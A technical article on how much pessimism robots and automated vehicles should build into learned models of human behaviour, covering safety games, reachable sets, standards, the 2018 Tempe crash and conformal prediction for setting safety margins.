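# Appropriate pessimism in learned models of people: robust safety assurances without undue caution

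## Why a model of people needs some pessimism, and why too much defeats it

A learned human model is a computer model, fitted to recorded behaviour, that predicts what a person will do next. It might predict a pedestrian's position two seconds from now, the path of a co-worker's arm or a user's reply to a chatbot. Driverless cars, robots and conversational systems have to choose their actions before they know how people will act, and predictions give them better information for that choice. But their safety then depends on the model. A car that plans only for a pedestrian's predicted position is unprepared if the pedestrian is anywhere else.

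Designers can prepare a system for unlikely behaviour by having it plan for more than the most likely forecast. The system's *pessimism* is how much more it plans for. Pessimism leads to *conservatism*, the performance a system loses by guarding against behaviour that does not occur, as when a car brakes for someone who never leaves the pavement.

Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) named the problem in *Human-AI Safety*, which tries to join control theory, the mathematics of steering machines, with research on generative AI. They list as an open challenge how to capture "appropriate pessimism" in data-driven models of people, so that safety assurances are robust but not unduly conservative. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, had already called it an outstanding challenge to make robots less conservative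 near people while keeping them robust to variation in human behaviour.

### What a safety assurance depends on

A safety assurance holds only under stated conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain. Bajcsy and Fisac note that for a system that keeps aircraft apart, these conditions include limits on each aircraft's thrust and angle of attack. When a system interacts with a person, the conditions must include limits on human behaviour. These limits are set by the *action bound*, which is the set of human actions that the safety analysis allows for in a given situation. The set can change from moment to moment. For example, it might be smaller for a person looking at an approaching car than for one looking at a phone.

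Bajcsy and Fisac state a theorem about systems with a *safety filter*, a mechanism that lets a system act freely until it needs a fallback action to stay safe. Suppose the system starts in a situation from which the fallback would keep it out of failure, and its safety check correctly predicts whether the fallback will work. Then the system never fails, whatever its ordinary program proposes, as long as the person stays within the action bound. The theorem guarantees nothing if the person leaves the bound. "Failure" here means a state that the system itself would recognise as a possible failure, so the guarantee doesn't cover a system that misreads the scene.

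Designers choose which human actions the bound includes. The widest bound, which Bajcsy and Fisac call maximally conservative, includes every action the person could take. A narrower bound, which they call normative, leaves some out. For example, it might exclude actions the person knows are harmful. Narrowing the bound makes a safety assurance easier to obtain, but more real people will then act in ways the bound excludes.

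### The safety game

To find out whether a system can stay safe against everything in the bound, control theorists set up a game, a method that goes back to Rufus Isaacs's work on pursuit and evasion in the 1950s. One player is the system. The other is an imagined adversary who takes the person's place and may use any action in the bound. Both care about a single number, the smallest distance to failure over the whole encounter. The system tries to make it large and the adversary tries to make it small:

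$$V(z_0) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{h}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(z_t)$$

Here $z_0$ is the initial situation, $\pi$ is the system's strategy, $h$ is the adversary's, and $\ell(z_t)$ is the distance to failure at time $t$, which becomes negative when failure occurs. The innermost minimum is over time because a collision after one second still counts even if the two parties are far apart after two. If $V$ is zero or more, the system has a strategy that avoids failure against every behaviour in the bound. If $V$ is negative, every strategy available to the system fails against some behaviour in the bound.

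The human model enters this formula only as the set from which $h$ draws its actions. Adding actions to that set can lower $V$ but never raise it. Bajcsy and Fisac stress that the adversary is a worst-case model, not a statistically calibrated one. An action that one person in a million would take therefore counts as much as one that half of people would take, as long as both are in the set.

The order of play also affects how pessimistic the analysis is. Bajcsy's doctoral thesis, *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), compares two versions of the game. In one, the system must announce its whole plan at the start, and the adversary replies with full knowledge of it. Bajcsy calls this "incredibly pessimistic" from the system's side. In the other, both players choose as they go along. The adversary sees the system's present action but none of its future ones, and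 the system can react to what the adversary has done so far. A designer can therefore make the analysis less pessimistic by accounting for the system's later reactions, without removing any actions from the bound.

### A vehicle and a person at the kerb

In an invented example, a vehicle travelling at 5 m/s is 10 m from a crossing, which it will reach in 2 s. A person stands at the kerb, 1.5 m from the vehicle's path, and the learned human model forecasts that the person will stay there for those 2 s. The vehicle draws a circle around the forecast position and plans as if the person could be anywhere inside it. The circle is the *prediction set*, the set of future positions meant to contain the true one, and its radius is the *margin*. If the margin is more than 1.5 m, the vehicle brakes because the circle reaches into its path; otherwise it passes.

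A person's top speed sets the largest margin worth considering. Someone who moves at up to 2 m/s could be anywhere within 4 m of where they started after 2 s. That disc is their *forward reachable set*, all the states they could reach in the time available. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (2019) links such predictions to robust control, which designs for the worst case. Choosing the smallest margin, zero, means treating the forecast as certain.

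As the margin increases from zero to 4 m, the vehicle's behaviour changes only once, at 1.5 m. Raising the margin from 0.2 m to 1.4 m therefore has no effect on the vehicle's caution or the person's safety here, while raising it from 1.4 m to 1.6 m makes the vehicle brake. The 1.4 m margin ignores some ordinary behaviour as well as wild behaviour, because a person averaging only 0.75 m/s, a strolling pace, could enter the path in time.

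Markkula (2022), in *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving*, asks how accurate such models need to be and suggests that modellers focus on the aspects of behaviour that most affect the interaction's success. For a person waiting at the kerb, the most important aspect is whether they step off. A model that predicted waiting people's positions to the nearest centimetre but missed the moment they set out would have a small average error and still be of no use to the vehicle.

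Forward reachable sets describe only the person, while the *backward reachable set* describes the person and the system together. It contains the situations from which the system can no longer be sure of avoiding failure, even though nothing has gone wrong yet. Bajcsy and Fisac give the example of a car approaching a traffic jam, where accelerating causes no immediate collision, but a few moments later braking can no longer prevent one. At the kerb, the vehicle enters this set when it is too close to stop and the person still has time to step in front of it. The size of the set depends on the action bound. If the analysis assumes that the person stands still, the vehicle can drive through the crossing without entering the set, but if it allows a 2 m/s dash, the vehicle has to start braking while it still has room to stop.

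### What goes wrong at either extreme

Allowing for every possible action gives the strongest assurance, and sometimes it is the right choice. Bajcsy's thesis gives the example of wind shaking an aircraft, where designers want protection from the strongest gusts. But people seldom try to crash into robots, and a robot that assumes they will is needlessly cautious in ordinary encounters. Bajcsy's lecture slides, *Safety & Uncertainty in Human-Robot Interaction*, show a robot car that abandons a merge and swerves away even though the human driver yields. However, the thesis acknowledges that any relaxation of the worst case weakens the analysis in the unlikely event that the human is an adversary.

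One experiment in Bajcsy's thesis tested both extremes. A small wheeled robot had to reach a point behind a walking person, whose position was tracked by motion capture. The robot's model included two places the person might be heading for, but the person walked to a third, midway between them. When the robot guarded against the full forward reachable set, it strayed so far from the straight line that it left the test area. When it relied on the model of the person's intentions, it kept predicting a turn towards one of the two known places, gave too little probability to the straight path between them, and collided with the person. In a compromise between the two, the robot used the model only to rule out very unlikely actions and guarded against all the others equally. It then corrected its course early and reached its goal without a collision.

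A single scenario shows that both failures can happen, but not how often. Simulations in the thesis give a rough measure of the trade-off. Bajcsy simulated a person walking at five levels of erratic behaviour, with seven starting points for each level. A prediction counted as accurate if the person's true future positions stayed inside the prediction set for the whole forecast period. Conservatism was measured as the set's volume as a share of the full forward reachable set, which by definition scores 100% on both measures. The compromise took up about 45% of that volume, roughly twice as much as the predictions that relied on the intention model, and its accuracy stayed high at every level. In further trials with destinations and obstacles missing from the model, the intention model's accuracy fell as the person's path departed further from its assumptions. Volume is only a proxy for lost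 performance, though, because at the kerb a prediction set can grow a good deal without affecting the vehicle, or grow by a few centimetres and stop it.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, appears to treat excess caution as a fault to correct. It has tried to make its vehicles "confidently assertive", according to WSJ's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025). Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at the company, told the newspaper that vehicles become disruptive when they are too passive, and that the change was necessary for expansion in busy San Francisco. A pedestrian there described a Waymo that began to accelerate as soon as he had cleared its front on a crosswalk. The newspaper's reporter said in a WUKY radio interview (2025) that Waymo denied intending to make its cars bend the rules of the road. These accounts do not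 separate the cars' models of people from the rest of their software.

The most severe form of excess caution is *freezing*, in which a system stops or refuses altogether because no useful action is safe against the whole prediction set. A milder sign is a high *override rate*, meaning that the safety mechanism often replaces the system's planned action.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 shows the danger of relying on a forecast of what a person will do. A test vehicle running Uber's driving software struck a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the software's predictions. The vehicle's sensors detected her 5.6 s before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle at different times, but never as a pedestrian, and each time the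 classification changed, it disregarded her earlier movement. It sometimes predicted that she would stay where she was and sometimes that she would travel along the neighbouring lane. Until 1.5 s before impact, every forecast had her staying out of the vehicle's path, and the vehicle did not slow down for her.

The vehicle had room to stop. At 3.9 s before impact it was 74 m from the point of collision and moving at 44.8 mph, and it could have stopped from that speed in about 42 m within the limits Uber had set on automatic braking. A prediction wide enough to include the lane ahead would have given it a reason to brake. Better classification or an attentive operator would also have helped. The operator was looking down until about a second before the crash.

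At 1.2 s before impact, the software forecast that the bicycle would be squarely in the vehicle's path, but it suppressed braking for one second. Uber told the NTSB that it had built in this delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. The vehicle was still travelling at 39 mph when it hit her. Excess caution can therefore do harm indirectly, because a system that often brakes for nothing gives its makers a reason to weaken the mechanism that protects people.

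### Where the data come in

Between these extremes, a designer can use a probabilistic model to leave out behaviour that is sufficiently unlikely. Bajcsy's thesis points out that a robot that avoids every position with a probability above zero must again avoid the full forward reachable set. Raising the threshold shrinks the set and makes safety depend more on the model. The *risk level*, α, is the highest probability the designer will accept of the person leaving the prediction set. *Coverage* is the fraction of cases in which the person's actual behaviour lies inside the set. With α = 0.05, coverage should be at least 95%.

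Whether a given margin achieves this depends on how people actually behave, which the model's own probabilities cannot establish. Designers therefore set the margin using *calibration data*, recorded human behaviour that they keep out of training. They keep it separate because a model usually fits its training examples better than new ones, so a margin based on its training errors would be too small. For the vehicle, calibration data could be recordings of people at kerbs, with the distance between each person's real and forecast positions after 2 s. Methods for setting the margin are still developing. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026), for instance, computes a measure of safety twice for each of many simulated encounters, once from the person's true actions and once from actions sampled from the model, and uses the comparison to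 set a robot's safety margin.

Such methods have trouble with rare behaviour. *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* (2021) argues that widespread use of safety-critical machines around people requires risk levels below one in a hundred million, and that learned estimates of human uncertainty become highly inaccurate well before risks get that low. Observing a one-in-a-million event even once takes about a million samples. More data extends the estimates to rarer events, but some events will still be too rare to estimate. Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge a related limitation of their own theorem. They expect learned models, which are approximate, to support only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, and such assurances leave room for very unlikely events with dramatic consequences.

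Even good coverage on the calibration data may not last, because people may behave differently in use from how they behaved in the data. This difference is called *distribution shift*. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of ways to give people grounds for trusting machines, notes that supervised learning generally assumes no such shift. A margin fitted to commuters at a kerb may be far too small for children leaving a school. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) describes this as a general weakness of data-driven models, which can predict wrongly in scenarios that the training data do not capture. Wider deployment brings more such scenarios. As Waymo spreads to 15 US cities, its vehicles keep running into unexpected situations that they have no script to handle, according to The Star's *Waymo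 is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

A system can detect some of these errors by keeping a running estimate of how well its model explains the person it is observing. This estimate is called *model confidence* and written β. Tian and colleagues' robot car considers a narrower range of driver actions while the driver behaves as the model predicts, and returns to the full set of possible actions when the driver does not.

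## Choosing which human behaviour the system must withstand

Before a system can adjust its caution during operation, a designer has to decide which human actions to include in the action bound. The designer can base the bound on what people are physically able to do, how they can be expected to behave, or what a learned human model predicts. These options lead to different decisions when a vehicle approaches a person at the kerb. A vehicle that plans for physical limits brakes, because the person could reach its path in time. If the designer assumes that people at a kerb wait for traffic, the vehicle passes. With a learned model, the decision depends on the probability the model assigns to the person stepping off and on how much probability the designer is willing to ignore. Bajcsy and Fisac note that, without good models of people, the safest choice has traditionally been a rigidly pessimistic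 bound.

### Physical limits and standards

Factory robots have the most settled rules. ISO 13855, an international standard last revised in 2024, covers where to place light curtains and other safeguards around machinery. Engineers who follow it assume a person walks towards the danger at 1.6 m/s, or reaches towards it at 2 m/s when the distance is short. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people, uses the same 1.6 m/s when the robot does not measure the person's speed.

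If a robot arm needs 0.1 s to react and 0.4 s to stop, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.8 m before it stops. The required separation is this 0.8 m plus the distance the arm travels in that time, with allowances for a reaching hand and for errors in measuring both positions. The calculation uses no forecast of the person's movement, so someone walking away from the robot is treated as if they were walking towards it.

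Most of ISO/TS 15066 has now moved into ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots. The second edition of Part 2, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers complete robot installations and has a mandatory annex on separation distance. The standard applies to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and it assumes that the people inside are working adults. The speed of 1.6 m/s is a brisk walk, and it is a sensible limit only because adults at work seldom run at machinery, whereas a child chasing a ball off a kerb can move faster.

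Physical bounds work best over short times, because the area a person could reach grows with the square of the time. Someone moving at up to 1.6 m/s could be anywhere within 0.8 m after half a second and anywhere within 3.2 m after two seconds, an area sixteen times larger. *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets* (Driggs-Campbell, Dong and colleagues, 2017) describes the same difficulty with Volvo's City Safety, an automatic braking system. Below 35 mph, the system calculated everywhere the car could be within the next 500 ms and checked whether a detected object lay in that region. At higher speeds the region grew so large that the system would have intervened too often.

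Nobody can restrict who uses a public road, so engineers working on automated driving try to cover behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable". IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumption that developers of a safety model must consider about other road users, such as how fast they may travel and how hard they may brake. It does not set the values, so two developers can both follow it and guard against different behaviour.

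Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua proposed in 2017, shows how much the numbers matter. It consists of explicit rules for driving, including a minimum distance to the car in front:

$$d_{\min} = v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v+a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B}$$

The following car travels at speed $v$ and the front car at $v_f$. During its response time $\rho$ the following car may accelerate at up to $a$, and then it brakes at $b$ or harder. The front car's action bound is a single number, $B$, the hardest it might brake. If the formula gives a negative distance, the minimum is zero. Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s, with $\rho$ = 0.5 s, $a$ = 2 m/s² and $b$ = 4 m/s². Assuming the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s² gives a minimum distance of 25.7 m, while assuming 6 m/s² gives 21.0 m. A following car that assumes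 6 m/s² fits into denser traffic but may hit a front car that brakes at 8 m/s².

### Assumptions about conduct

RSS requires a designer to define acceptable driving for every kind of situation, but the RSS paper does so formally for only a few, such as changing lanes. *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (Inala, Ma and colleagues, 2021) assumes only that someone who can no longer be sure of avoiding an accident takes a *backup action*, such as braking. Until then, the person may act in any way.

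The designer specifies one backup action for the robot, which people should be able to anticipate, and a range of backup actions for the human. In Inala and colleagues' driving tests, the robot's backup action was to brake without turning, and the human's range was to brake at least half as hard as the robot while steering up to 18° either way. Each time the robot's ordinary program proposes an action, a safety filter calculates what could happen if the robot took that action once and then braked, while the human used any mixture of backup actions. The filter allows the action only if every possible outcome avoids a collision and leaves both at rest. Otherwise the robot brakes.

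Inala and colleagues tested this on merging, crossing an intersection and turning left across traffic. The robot's ordinary program ignored other people and drove straight for its goal. With simulated drivers, over 100 runs for each result, the filtered robot had no collisions and took only slightly longer than the unfiltered one. Then 18 volunteers drove the human car by keyboard, with instructions to put safety first but try to reach their goal before the robot. With them, the filtered robot collided somewhat more often than a slower planner that assumed people would keep their current velocity. The method is proved to avoid collisions with people who behave as assumed, so some volunteers evidently behaved differently. The researchers had tuned the backup actions to be as aggressive as the simulated drivers would allow, and they suggest tuning to data from real drivers and choosing more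 conservative settings.

They call the property "safety modulo fault" and explain that "fault" does not mean blaming the human driver. The designer is responsible for choosing assumptions that reasonable drivers will satisfy. But the physical risk still falls on the people in the encounter, including those who cannot take the backup action. For instance, a designer might assume that a pedestrian who has stepped off the kerb will step back if the vehicle keeps coming. This assumption does not protect someone who is looking at a phone or walks too slowly to retreat. If the designer adds weaker responses to the range, such as stopping late or not at all, the vehicle must be able to avoid a collision even when the person responds that way, and its override rate goes up.

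### Turning a forecast into a set

A learned human model produces probabilities, which the designer has to convert into a set of positions. The simplest rule is to keep every position whose probability exceeds a threshold, ε, but the result depends on how finely the designer divides the ground. Suppose a model cannot predict where the person at the kerb will go and spreads the probability evenly over the 4 m disc. If the squares are 1 m wide, each receives about 2% of the probability, and a threshold of 1% keeps them all. If they are 0.25 m wide, each receives about 0.12%, so the same threshold removes every square and the vehicle plans as if nobody were there. One planner in Bajcsy's thesis reduces this problem by adding up the probability over the whole region the robot might occupy.

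Alternatively, the designer can add positions to the set, starting with the most likely, until their total probability reaches a chosen level, such as 95%. This set is never empty, and it grows when the model is less certain.

Driggs-Campbell and colleagues build their *empirical reachable set* directly from recorded paths. It is the smallest region that contains a chosen share of them. An optimisation program selects which paths to include and draws upper and lower boundaries around them to minimise the enclosed area. The researchers collected 1,000 lane changes from ten people in simulated traffic and built separate regions for keeping to a lane and changing lanes. They then checked how many paths in a validation set stayed inside these regions. The table gives each region's size as a share of the area the car could reach at its current speed.

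| Recorded paths kept | Lane keeping: validation paths inside | Lane keeping: size of region | Lane changing: validation paths inside | Lane changing: size of region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 36% | 84% | 89% |
| 90% | 72% | 28% | 68% | 57% |
| 80% | 63% | 21% | 66% | 49% |
| 50% | 31% | 9% | 48% | 25% |

A region that held 90% of the recorded paths held only 72% of the validation paths for lane keeping and 68% for lane changing. Even when the region included every recorded path, 16% of the validation lane changes went outside it. Drivers evidently varied more than the recordings showed. Because the method minimises area, it also penalises sideways movement and tends to drop the paths with extreme steering first, as Driggs-Campbell and colleagues acknowledge. Those paths include sudden swerves, which a neighbouring car needs to allow for.

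### Removing only the unlikely actions

*A Robust Control Framework for Human Motion Prediction* (Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) applies the threshold to actions rather than positions. It uses the compromise predictor that got the wheeled robot past the walking person in Bajcsy's thesis. The predictor assumes the person walks at a steady 0.6 m/s towards one of two goals. For each goal, the probability of a heading follows a bell curve centred on the goal's direction, with a standard deviation of 45°.

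Suppose the goals lie 45° to the person's left and 45° to the right, the robot considers them equally likely, and the threshold, δ, is 0.1. (The figures below are probability densities per radian, since a heading is a continuous quantity.) The prediction then goes as follows:

1. Combine the two bell curves, weighting each by the probability of its goal. Straight ahead gets a density of 0.31, and a heading 90° to the right gets 0.16.
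2. Discard every heading with a density below δ. Both of these stay in.
3. Move the person a short distance along each remaining heading, treating all of them as equally possible.
4. For each of these moves, update the probabilities of the goals as if the robot had seen the person make it. A move towards the left-hand goal raises that goal's probability from 50% to 88%.
5. Repeat from every new combination of position and goal probabilities until the end of the forecast. The prediction set is all the positions reached.

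The published method uses the same logic in continuous time, so the goal probabilities change gradually. Updating these probabilities keeps the set from growing too large, because without the update the prediction would allow the person to pick a new goal at random at every step. After the move to the left, a heading 90° to the right has a density of only 0.04, so the robot discards it.

*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* states that, for this method to work, every action that is likely given the person's true goal must also pass the threshold under the robot's current beliefs. The set then includes every position the person can reach by such actions, even if the exact probabilities are wrong.

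Dependence on exact probabilities helps explain why the robot that relied fully on its model of intentions hit the person walking midway between the goals. At each step, walking straight ahead is only one standard deviation from the direction of either goal. But a model with fixed goals treats such deviations as random noise that averages out. After 16 independent steps, the average heading has a standard deviation of about 11° around the goal's direction, so a person still walking straight ahead is about four standard deviations away, and the model gives their position almost no probability. The threshold method keeps that position in its prediction because each step was likely enough on its own.

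### Choosing among bounds prepared in advance

Solving the safety game for two cars takes hours, which is too slow to repeat each time a new forecast changes the bound. In *Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2020) avoid this delay by preparing a few bounds beforehand. They took about 4,300 pairs of acceleration and turning rate from the forecasts of a predictor trained on real traffic at a T-intersection and a roundabout. They grouped these pairs into six driving modes: slowing down, holding steady, speeding up, turning left, turning right and going round a roundabout. They then used the smallest rectangle around each group's points as the action bound for that mode.

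The researchers then solved the game once for each mode and stored the answers. During a drive, the robot car forecasts the other car's path, works out which mode it belongs to and looks up the stored answer. If the forecast fits none of the six modes, the robot car uses a seventh answer, calculated from the other car's physical limits.

In simulation, Li and colleagues compared this method with one that always assumed the physical limits. Across six test cases, the cars came within 1 m of each other 55 times with no safety controller, 4 times with the mode-based bounds and twice with the physical limits. The narrower bounds made the robot car stray less from its planned path in five of the six cases. The average deviation fell from 4.70 m to 2.95 m in one roundabout case, but rose from 2.01 m to 3.39 m in one intersection case. There, the safety controller steered the car away from the other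 driver and up to the kerb, and the controller for avoiding kerbs then pushed it further off course.

The simulated human car followed the predictor's forecast exactly, so the experiment shows how much a narrower bound helps when the forecast is right, but it did not test wrong forecasts. Li and colleagues describe their guarantee as probabilistic. Its probability is the forecast path's probability multiplied by the mode's. If these were 90% and 80%, and both figures were accurate, the guarantee would hold with 72% probability.

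### Why a probability threshold is not a guarantee

Even with a perfect model, a risk threshold applied to each moment can leave the risk of the whole encounter well above that threshold. The planner in Bajcsy's thesis accepts a path if the probability of collision stays below the threshold at every moment. With a threshold of 1% and 20 moments, the total risk could be as high as 20%. If a designer instead applies the threshold to each person separately, the total risk grows with the size of the crowd. Ten people who each independently pose a 1% risk together pose a risk of nearly 10%.

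Real models also have errors, which carry over to any prediction set chosen with a probability threshold. Suppose the model gives the person at the kerb a 2% chance of stepping off, and the designer keeps the most likely 95% of the probability. The prediction set can then leave out stepping off altogether. If one person in ten steps off at this kerb, that set will miss what people do at least 10% of the time, and the designer can't tell this from the model's output.

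The error is likely to be worst for actions that are missing from the data. A model usually learns by raising the probability of the actions it was trained on, which leaves very little for anything else because the total is fixed. If nobody in the recordings ran into the road, a threshold of 1% will exclude running, and a threshold of 0.01% may well exclude it too. Lowering the threshold adds actions in the order the model ranks them, so the system guards against an unfamiliar action only once it also guards against every action ranked as more likely. Methods such as conformal prediction, which sets a margin from held-out data, can correct for errors that show up in those data, but not for behaviour that is missing there too.

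Physical limits are therefore still a useful fallback when the bound comes mainly from a model, as in the seventh stored answer of Li and colleagues. But the car uses that answer only when a forecast fits none of the six modes. If the predictor confidently forecasts a left turn and the driver goes straight on, the car uses the wrong bound and at first has no sign of the error.

### Pessimism hidden in the horizon

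A set of allowed actions can be more pessimistic than it looks, because the adversary in the safety game may choose the most extreme action at every moment. Suppose a designer divides the 2 s forecast at the kerb into ten intervals and allows any speed that people reach at least 10% of the time. The prediction set must then include a person who moves at the highest allowed speed in all ten intervals. If speed varied independently between intervals, the probability of this would be one in ten billion. If people who hurry keep hurrying, it could be close to one in ten. The actual probability depends on how long people keep up their speed, which a threshold on single actions does not take into account.

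*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* calculates how much a person's persistent action can delay a robot in recognising how they are moving. The robot starts with a 90% belief that the person is moving at random and a 10% belief that they are walking straight ahead with small deviations, which is what they are actually doing. If the person can only take headings above a likelihood threshold, the robot needs at least 3.2 s and at most 11.2 s to become 90% sure that they are walking straight ahead. It takes 3.2 s when the person walks perfectly straight and 11.2 s when they hold a heading 15° off the line throughout, which is the least likely heading the threshold allows. A robot that waits for the worst case before it trusts the model therefore has to stay cautious more than three times as long as it would in the best case.

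Raising the threshold on actions removes some of this hidden pessimism, but it can exclude paths that people really take along with implausible ones. The person who walked between the two goals also kept to a moderately likely heading for the whole walk, and the robot avoided them only because its prediction set included such paths. A better remedy is to model how one action follows from another, as the updated goal probabilities do, though the prediction set then depends more on the model being right.

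Uncertainty about how a vehicle responds to its controls adds further pessimism, because a cautious calculation has to combine the worst driver inputs with the worst vehicle model consistent with the data. In *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty*, Das and Ornik (2026) speed up this calculation by considering only how far another vehicle could travel in one direction, such as towards the robot. From all the vehicle models that fit the stated uncertainty, their method selects one that reaches nearly as far as any in that direction and calculates the reachable set for that model alone. On a model of a small vehicle with uncertainties of 10–18% in its responses, this took 0.154 s, compared with 0.457 s for the full calculation. The time saving disappears if the planner needs more than two directions.

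The quicker calculation fell up to 4.8% short of the full one in the directions Das and Ornik report. The full calculation may overestimate the true reach, so the real shortfall could be smaller, but a designer who wants a strict guarantee would have to add the shortfall back as extra margin. Das and Ornik also chose the driver's possible inputs by hand, as a fixed range around the current acceleration and steering. A driver who brakes or swerves harder than this range allows can leave the reachable set even if the vehicle model is perfect.

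## Setting the margin from held-out data

*Split conformal prediction* sets the margin by ranking a model's errors on calibration data, and its guarantee holds for any model, however poor. Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues first described the method in 2002, and Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the theory behind it. For the vehicle at the kerb, it works as follows:

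1. Train the human model on one set of recordings, and keep $n$ further encounters as calibration data.
2. In each calibration encounter, measure the distance between the person's forecast and actual positions after 2 s. This distance is the encounter's *score*.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. For a risk level α, calculate $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The $k$th smallest score is the margin.

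Suppose the designer has 99 encounters, and the 90th, 95th and 99th smallest errors are 0.8 m, 1.1 m and 2.6 m. The person stands 1.5 m from the vehicle's path, so whether the vehicle brakes depends on the chosen risk level.

| Risk level | Rank | Margin | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 0.8 m | passes |
| 5% | 95 | 1.1 m | passes |
| 1% | 99 | 2.6 m | brakes |
| 0.5% | 100 | 4 m (physical limit) | brakes |

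At 0.5%, the rule requires the 100th smallest of 99 errors, which does not exist. The data therefore set no upper bound on the margin, so the vehicle uses the physical limit instead.

### Why the ranking gives coverage

The proof needs one assumption, *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the calibration encounters and the new one is equally likely. Independent encounters with people from one population satisfy it.

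Rank the new encounter's score together with the $n$ calibration scores. If no two scores are equal, the new one is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to $n+1$, because every order is equally likely. The person stays within the margin exactly when that rank is $k$ or lower. Therefore

$$P(\text{person stays within the margin}) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge \frac{(n+1)(1-\alpha)}{n+1} = 1-\alpha$$

Ties can only raise this probability. Without ties, coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1), since rounding up adds less than one rank. Coverage is therefore only slightly above the target, but the margin can still be large because the model forecasts badly, and the vehicle will then brake for nearly everyone. Only a better model or a better score can shrink the margin without raising the risk.

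Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in applying the method. The proof holds for any score the designer fixes in advance, so the score can reflect what is dangerous. At the kerb, a person who drifts 0.8 m along the pavement gets the same score as one who moves 0.8 m towards the road. If the score counted only movement towards the road beyond the forecast, drift along the pavement would no longer enlarge the margin.

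The vehicle's own driving can cause distribution shift, which breaks exchangeability. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) points out that recordings of people crossing in front of a slow car are not exchangeable with encounters in which the car accelerates. The basic rule neither corrects for shifted data nor updates the margin as the system runs, though methods exist for both.

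### How much data a risk level needs

The required rank exists only if $k$ is no larger than $n$, so α must be at least 1/(n + 1). This means 99 encounters support a risk level of 1% and no lower, and 999 support 0.1%. Some researchers want a risk level of one in a hundred million for machines used widely around people, which would take almost a hundred million encounters.

A better ranking rule would not remove this limit. A new person's error is larger than all $n$ recorded errors with probability 1/(n + 1), and the designer cannot tell from the recordings how much larger. To go further, they must assume something about unseen errors, such as the shape of their distribution or a top speed. Even at the limit, the 2.6 m margin comes from a single encounter, so one mislabelled recording could change it.

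The guarantee also averages over the calibration sets the designer might have collected. The designer usually has only one, and the people in it may happen to be unusually predictable. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the exact distribution of the resulting coverage for independent encounters without ties. With 99 encounters and a 10% risk level, the standard deviation of the coverage is about 3 percentage points. With the same number of encounters and a 1% risk level, about one calibration set in seven gives a margin that more than 2% of people will move outside.

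A designer can guard against an unlucky set by choosing a higher rank. With 99 encounters, a designer who wants to be at least 95% sure that true coverage is 90% or more would use the 95th error instead of the 90th. This raises the margin from 0.8 m to 1.1 m, and the extra 0.3 m is needed because there are so few recordings.

### Covering a whole path and several people

A margin for the person's position after 2 s gives no assurance about where they are after 1 s. To cover the whole path, the designer can divide the accepted risk among the time steps. Because the risks at separate steps can add up, a total risk of 5% split equally over 20 steps allows 0.25% per step. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) used this method in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*. They believe their planner was the first to give valid safety guarantees around moving agents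 without assumptions about the predictor or the distribution of the agents' paths, though they did assume that the robot's actions don't change the agents' behaviour.

Lindemann and colleagues tested this on simulated scenes with three pedestrians, using 2,000 trajectories for calibration. The margin at each step was the fifth largest of the 2,000 errors. The pedestrians stayed inside the prediction sets at every step in 498 of 500 test trajectories, or 99.6%. The target was 95%, so the sets were larger than necessary. Adding the risks treats each step's misses as if they happened in different encounters, but a person who is far from the forecast at one step is usually still far from it at the next.

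Dividing the risk across time steps also requires more data. With 99 encounters, a total risk of 10% and 20 time steps, the margin at each step would have to be the 100th error in a set of 99, so it goes back to the physical limit unless the designer collects at least 199 encounters. Lindemann and colleagues had this problem in a second test, where a simulated car crossed an intersection with four pedestrians. The drive had 60 steps, but they divided the risk by only 30 because they had just 1,500 calibration trajectories. Dividing by 60 would have made the largest recorded error the margin at every step. The car broke its safety distance in one of 100 runs, but the proof covered only half the drive, and the researchers had made further practical changes to the planner.

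The alternative is to give each encounter one score, the largest error at any time on the path. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues describe this for a car and a pedestrian. The ranking then uses the full risk level, so 99 encounters are enough for a 10% risk level regardless of the number of time steps. But this gives a single radius for the whole path. Errors usually grow with time, so a radius large enough for the end of the forecast is needlessly large at the start.

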